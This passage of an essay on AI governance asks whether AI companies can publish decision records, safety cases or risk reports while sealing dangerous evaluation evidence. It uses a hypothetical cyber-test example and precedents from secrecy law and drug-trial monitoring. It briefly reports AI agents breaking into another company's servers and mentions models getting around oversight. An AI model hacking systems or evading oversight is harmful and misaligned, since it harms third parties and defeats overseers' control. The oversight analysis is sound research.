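Many readers also have decisions of their own to make. A hospital that is thinking of connecting the model to its network needs to know the test result and the conditions under which the company ran the test. Knowing that the company decided well is not enough, because a release that was right for most customers could still leave the hospital with a risk it should avoid. The first premise is therefore reasonable for voters who supervise a decision, but not for people who have to act on it.

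### Can the process be published without the evidence?

Governments publish much about how they keep secrets. Anyone can read the American rules for classifying documents without learning what any classified document contains. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, explains why this helps. He calls a secret shallow if ordinary citizens know that someone is withholding relevant information and can estimate roughly what it is. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its very existence, so nobody else can question it. Most secrets fall in between, depending on how many people know, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

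Pozen wants Congress to require officials to disclose the types of action they have taken, their reasons, the process and the legal authority, but not the specific content. He expects less from freedom of information requests, because people can't request a record they don't know exists. The Vaughn index of withheld AI records existed only because Protect Democracy knew there was a framework to ask for. Sweden's agencies keep an official register of their documents, and Pozen suggests that American departments could at least list the types of documents they produce. An AI company could similarly keep a public register with one line for every decision to release a model or let its staff use it. Without a register, the company could publish careful records of its good decisions and leave out the bad ones.

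A general description can be accurate and still leave the public unprepared. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government kept military plans secret, but hardly anyone could have guessed that it was running radiation experiments on people. Pozen uses this case to show the limits of Thompson's approach. Similarly, a company that announced only that it "tests for cyber risk" would not have prepared anyone for agents that break into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

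A very specific description can give the secret away. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), the police can announce that they carry out surprise raids on the mafia, but if they also announce the date, the gangsters will hide. Sometimes even the reason for refusing to release a document would reveal what is in it, and some agencies will neither confirm nor deny that a document exists. The entry suggests that the public could debate a general rule on when such answers are acceptable, as long as someone checks how officials use it.

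So the second premise usually holds, but only at the right level of detail. A practical test, based on Pozen's definition of a shallow secret, is whether a reader of the decision record could estimate what kind of information is missing.

### Do bad decisions show in how people made them?

An outsider with no knowledge of engineering could have recognised the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger as a bad one from an honest record of how it was made. On the evening before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), because rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA staff objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and the officials who gave final approval did not hear about the dispute. A seal failed the next day, and seven people died.

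Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 is a milder case. Some participants changed their answers after the company followed up, and readers could see that this was a weak way to gather evidence without knowing anything about the model's abilities.

But a process can look strict and still produce false results, as the pollution audits in Gujarat did. A careful reader of the audit rules might have noticed that the plants chose and paid their auditors, but could not have worked out from the rules how many readings were false.

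As a rough calculation, suppose again that 10% of models are dangerous, and that the record has a visible flaw for half of the dangerous models and a tenth of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 dangerous ones and 90 safe ones would have flawed records. A flaw therefore raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 36%, while a clean record lowers it only to 5.8%.

Even that modest reassurance could disappear, because companies would learn which flaws readers look for and tidy their procedures without making better decisions. If only a tenth of the dangerous models had flawed records, a clean record would leave the risk at 10%. Readers can therefore use decision records to catch some bad decisions, but should be slower to treat a clean record as evidence of a good decision.

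### Can someone check the account?

For decisions that follow a fixed rule, computer scientists have a good answer. Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), considered automated decisions such as which tax returns to audit. Publishing the rule would help people cheat, and publishing the software would not prove that the tax agency had actually used it. They proposed roughly this procedure:

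1. The agency publishes a hash commitment to its rule before it makes any decisions.
2. For each taxpayer, it commits to the data it used and announces the result.
3. It provides a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule gives that result for that data.
4. A court or oversight body can later demand the rule itself and check that it is lawful.

Taxpayers then know that the agency applied the same rule to everyone. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, and it does not guarantee that the rule is a good one. In 2011 the State Department had to cancel the results of its visa lottery because a computer error had drawn about 90% of the winners from the first two days of the month-long entry period. If the error had been in the committed rule, a proof would have shown only that the government applied the faulty rule consistently.

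The company in the cyber example could use this method to prove that six is less than 20, but not that the benefits of release justify the remaining risk, because that is a judgement rather than a calculation. To confirm that the company's leaders considered the evidence honestly, someone would have to attend the meeting or read the minutes.

Mokrosinska describes how this can go wrong in parliamentary committees that oversee secret programmes. Members of the governing party may not want to criticise their own ministers, and the committee may see only what the people keeping the secrets choose to provide. She suggests including opposition members, as Germany does, and giving committees more power to demand documents. She also cites a proposal to let a small committee pass what it learns to a larger group, so that the committee's members know others may later judge their work. AI companies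 could similarly let someone else choose the reviewer and let the reviewer ask for any document the decision-makers saw.

### Acceptance and justified trust

People may accept a decision more readily if they know how it was made. Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin and colleagues tested this in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014). Participants read fictional accounts of representatives making a decision at a school, which varied in how open the process was, and rated how acceptable they found the procedure.

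Representatives could increase acceptance of their decisions by carefully explaining their reasons afterwards, even if they had met behind closed doors. Opening the meetings increased acceptance further only when participants saw something close to ideal deliberation, with people listening to each other and arguing on the merits.

Openness can also reduce trust. In an earlier experiment on how Swedish health services set priorities, de Fine Licht found that telling people more about the process could have this effect. She later found that openness was less helpful in policy areas where officials must weigh lives and health against money. Releasing a powerful AI model can involve a similar trade-off, so a frank record of the decision may well be unpopular.

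These results are encouraging for a company that wants public acceptance, but they do not show that its decisions deserve it. The participants could not check whether the reasons were honest, and a company that made a bad decision could also write a careful explanation. Trust is justified only if a bad decision would probably have left a different record. Giving readers better grounds for trust can also reduce acceptance. If a company reports that one of its five reviewers opposed release, for example, some readers will like the decision less.

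### Trial monitoring committees

Medicine has the best working example of a public process built around sealed evidence. A large drug trial can last for years, and someone has to watch for harm in the meantime. But early results swing by chance, and if doctors and patients saw them, some might drop out or treat the two groups differently. Many trials therefore use an independent monitoring committee, usually of doctors and statisticians, which works like this:

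1. Before it sees any results, the committee agrees a charter with the company or institution running the trial. The charter sets out who the members are, when they will meet, what they will review and which results would normally lead them to recommend stopping.
2. During the trial, only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports see how the two groups compare.
3. After each meeting, the committee makes a bare recommendation to continue, change or stop the trial.
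4. At the end, the researchers unseal the data and are supposed to publish the results.

In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, on about 15,000 people. The committee monitoring the trial found 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 among the others. The difference crossed a boundary set in advance, and the committee recommended stopping. Pfizer ended the trial on December 2. Two days earlier its chief executive had told investors that the drug would be one of the most important of its generation, so apparently even he had not seen the sealed data. The full results appeared in a medical journal the next year.

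A committee can also correct a company's summary. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring committee, which had seen newer data, complained that the announcement was outdated and overly favourable, and a government institute made the complaint public within a day. AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76% that week. The change was small, but the public learned of the problem only because someone outside the company had seen the data and could object.

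This system meets the four premises unusually well. Deaths are easy to count, the charter limits how far the committee can change its mind, and the data eventually come out, though this last step is the least reliable. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in The Lancet in 2020 that researchers had met the American one-year deadline for reporting results in only 41% of trials, and had still not reported results for 36%.

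The committee also advises only on whether a trial should continue. Regulators see the full data before they approve a drug. Monitoring committees are therefore a precedent for temporarily sealing evidence and publishing a decision record in its place, but not for replacing the evidence permanently. An AI company could similarly promise to publish its test once it has retired the model and no longer needs the tasks, withholding only transcripts that are still dangerous.

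### Safety cases or risk reports?

A safety case with its evidence removed would be one kind of decision record. For the cyber test, the main claim might be that releasing the model will not give attackers a dangerous advantage. The company could support it with three others: that the model cannot break into well-defended networks, that the test brought out the model's best performance, and that the model's safeguards will stop most misuse. Each would end with a note that the company is withholding the evidence. Readers could see that the claim about well-defended networks is worth little if the test did not bring out the model's best performance, and could ask an outside reviewer to concentrate on whether it did. But they would learn only about the evidence that the company chose to build its argument on.

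In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asks companies to compile a report of all the significant evidence about current and near-future risk, whether or not it is reassuring. The report would include incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It would not have to conclude how high the risk is.

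Greenblatt doubts that companies will write safety cases that hold up against the risks that worry him most. He also thinks asking researchers to argue that a model is safe would distort their thinking, especially if the company would release the model anyway. People disagree widely about the risks of powerful AI, so he would rather give them the evidence than one side's argument.

Greenblatt considers the objection that this lets companies off too lightly. According to the objection, developers should have to show that their models are safe, because they can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it. Readers might then take a thin risk report to mean that there is no compelling evidence of danger, whereas a failed safety case would show them that the company could not argue that its model was safe. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers, but he expects that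 companies would write bad safety cases and that pointing this out would not be enough to make anyone act. He wants companies to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and would accept a safety case inside a risk report, where others could criticise it.

Greenblatt's argument for risk reports over safety cases is the stronger one when readers can see most of the evidence. Sealing the evidence weakens a risk report more, because its main purpose is to compile evidence, while a safety case still shows the structure of its argument. Greenblatt partly addresses this by asking for narrow redactions under a published policy, a clear flag wherever a redaction hides something important, and an outside reviewer to comment on the redactions. When evidence is sealed, the best compromise is probably to publish a safety case without the evidence, along with a list of the kinds of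 evidence that count against its conclusion.

OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and would require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and then to release. Its main published commitments are older and do not specify how much of each safety case the public will see. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. That promise does not cover the argument connecting the findings to a decision, or models that only staff use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers models used inside the company only in some cases, for risks that come from models getting around oversight.

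According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The company could therefore publish what the group recommended for each safety case and whether the leaders agreed, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### What companies have promised in advance

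A reader can judge whether a company followed its rules only if the rules are clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the low scores are not entirely due to a lack of known methods.

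| What a decision record would rely on | What the frameworks offered |
|---|---|
| A danger line in numbers | Eight of 12 companies scored 10% or less |
| A stated level of acceptable risk | None combined how likely a harm is with how bad it would be |
| A procedure for deciding on release | Nine of 12 scored at least 50% |
| Someone whose job is to challenge executives | Seven of 12 scored 10% or less |
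| Freedom for outside evaluators to report what they find | All 12 scored zero |

Most thresholds used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". A company with such a threshold can write a flawless decision record after almost any result.

Stelling and colleagues write in their summary that it is unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, but their detailed results show that executives usually have the last word and that release procedures were among the stronger parts of the frameworks. The larger problem is how much discretion executives keep. OpenAI's leaders, for example, could decide without waiting for their advisory group. Google DeepMind's framework became vaguer during the study. An earlier version named three internal councils that might review decisions, while a later one mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". The company also removed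 an example, a doubling of the pace of AI research, from one of its thresholds.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their promises rather than their behaviour, so a careless company with a detailed policy could outscore a careful one that publishes little. They also gave credit for having a threshold, even if it was far too high. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether this influenced the scoring. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they assessed.

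### A decision record for the cyber test

The company with the cyber test could publish the following record, which omits the score to show how much a reader can learn from the process alone.

| Entry | What the company publishes |
|---|---|
| Question | Should we sell access to the model with our standard safeguards? |
| Who decided | The chief executive, on March 18, after five reviewers voted four to one in favour |
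| Rule | We would not release a model that broke into 20 or more of 50 simulated networks. We set this line on March 1 and published a hash of it that day. |
| Evidence considered | The 50-task test, run on March 10 with safeguards off and ten attempts per task; a separate test of the safeguards. We ran no other cyber tests. |
| Evidence against release | The model did better than our previous one. It had only standard tools, and a skilled attacker would have better ones. |
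| Outcome | The model was below the line, and we released it. |
| Dissent | One reviewer wanted to wait for a test with specialist tools. The chief executive disagreed, but ordered that test for June. |
| What we are withholding | The tasks and transcripts, because they contain attack techniques; the score, for commercial reasons |
| What would change our minds | A result of 20 or more in June, or evidence that customers are using the model for serious attacks |
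| Outside check | A reviewer we did not choose attended the meeting and compared this record with the minutes. She did not check the test itself. |

The dissent is probably the most informative entry, because the company had an obvious reason to leave it out. It also gives journalists a question to ask in June. If the company never reports the new test, readers will know something is missing, which they could not have known from an ordinary assurance.

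The record of the meeting would be the same if the model had solved 19 tasks instead of six. Adding the score would help readers more than any further detail about the meeting.

### What the record would miss

The company could follow every step and still rely on bad data. Suppose the simulated network crashed during 15 of the 44 tasks the model failed, and nobody noticed. If the model would otherwise have solved all 15, its score should have been 21, above the danger line. The staff would have written the record honestly and the reviewer at the meeting would have confirmed it, but the decision would have been wrong under the company's own rule. Someone would have had to read the transcripts or rerun the test to catch the error.

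The company could also write its account after making up its mind. Its chief executive might have promised the model to a large customer in February, then held the March meeting so that there would be minutes to publish. In a similar case in 2019, the US Supreme Court found that the government's official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, to help enforce voting rights law, appeared to be "contrived". Emails and testimony showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question long before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his staff had looked for a department to make the request. The challengers needed evidence from outside the official record to show this. A hash published on March 1 would prove that the company had written its rule by then, but not that the rule had influenced the decision.

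Sometimes the threshold itself would reveal the secret. Suppose the company had privately learned that one brand of hospital drug pump had a serious flaw, and decided not to release any model that could exploit it. If it published that rule, attackers would know which pump to study. It could publish a vaguer rule about "medical devices", but then readers could not tell whether it had tested the flawed pump or a much safer one. Until the manufacturer fixed the flaw, readers would have to rely on a reviewer who had seen the full rule and the test results.
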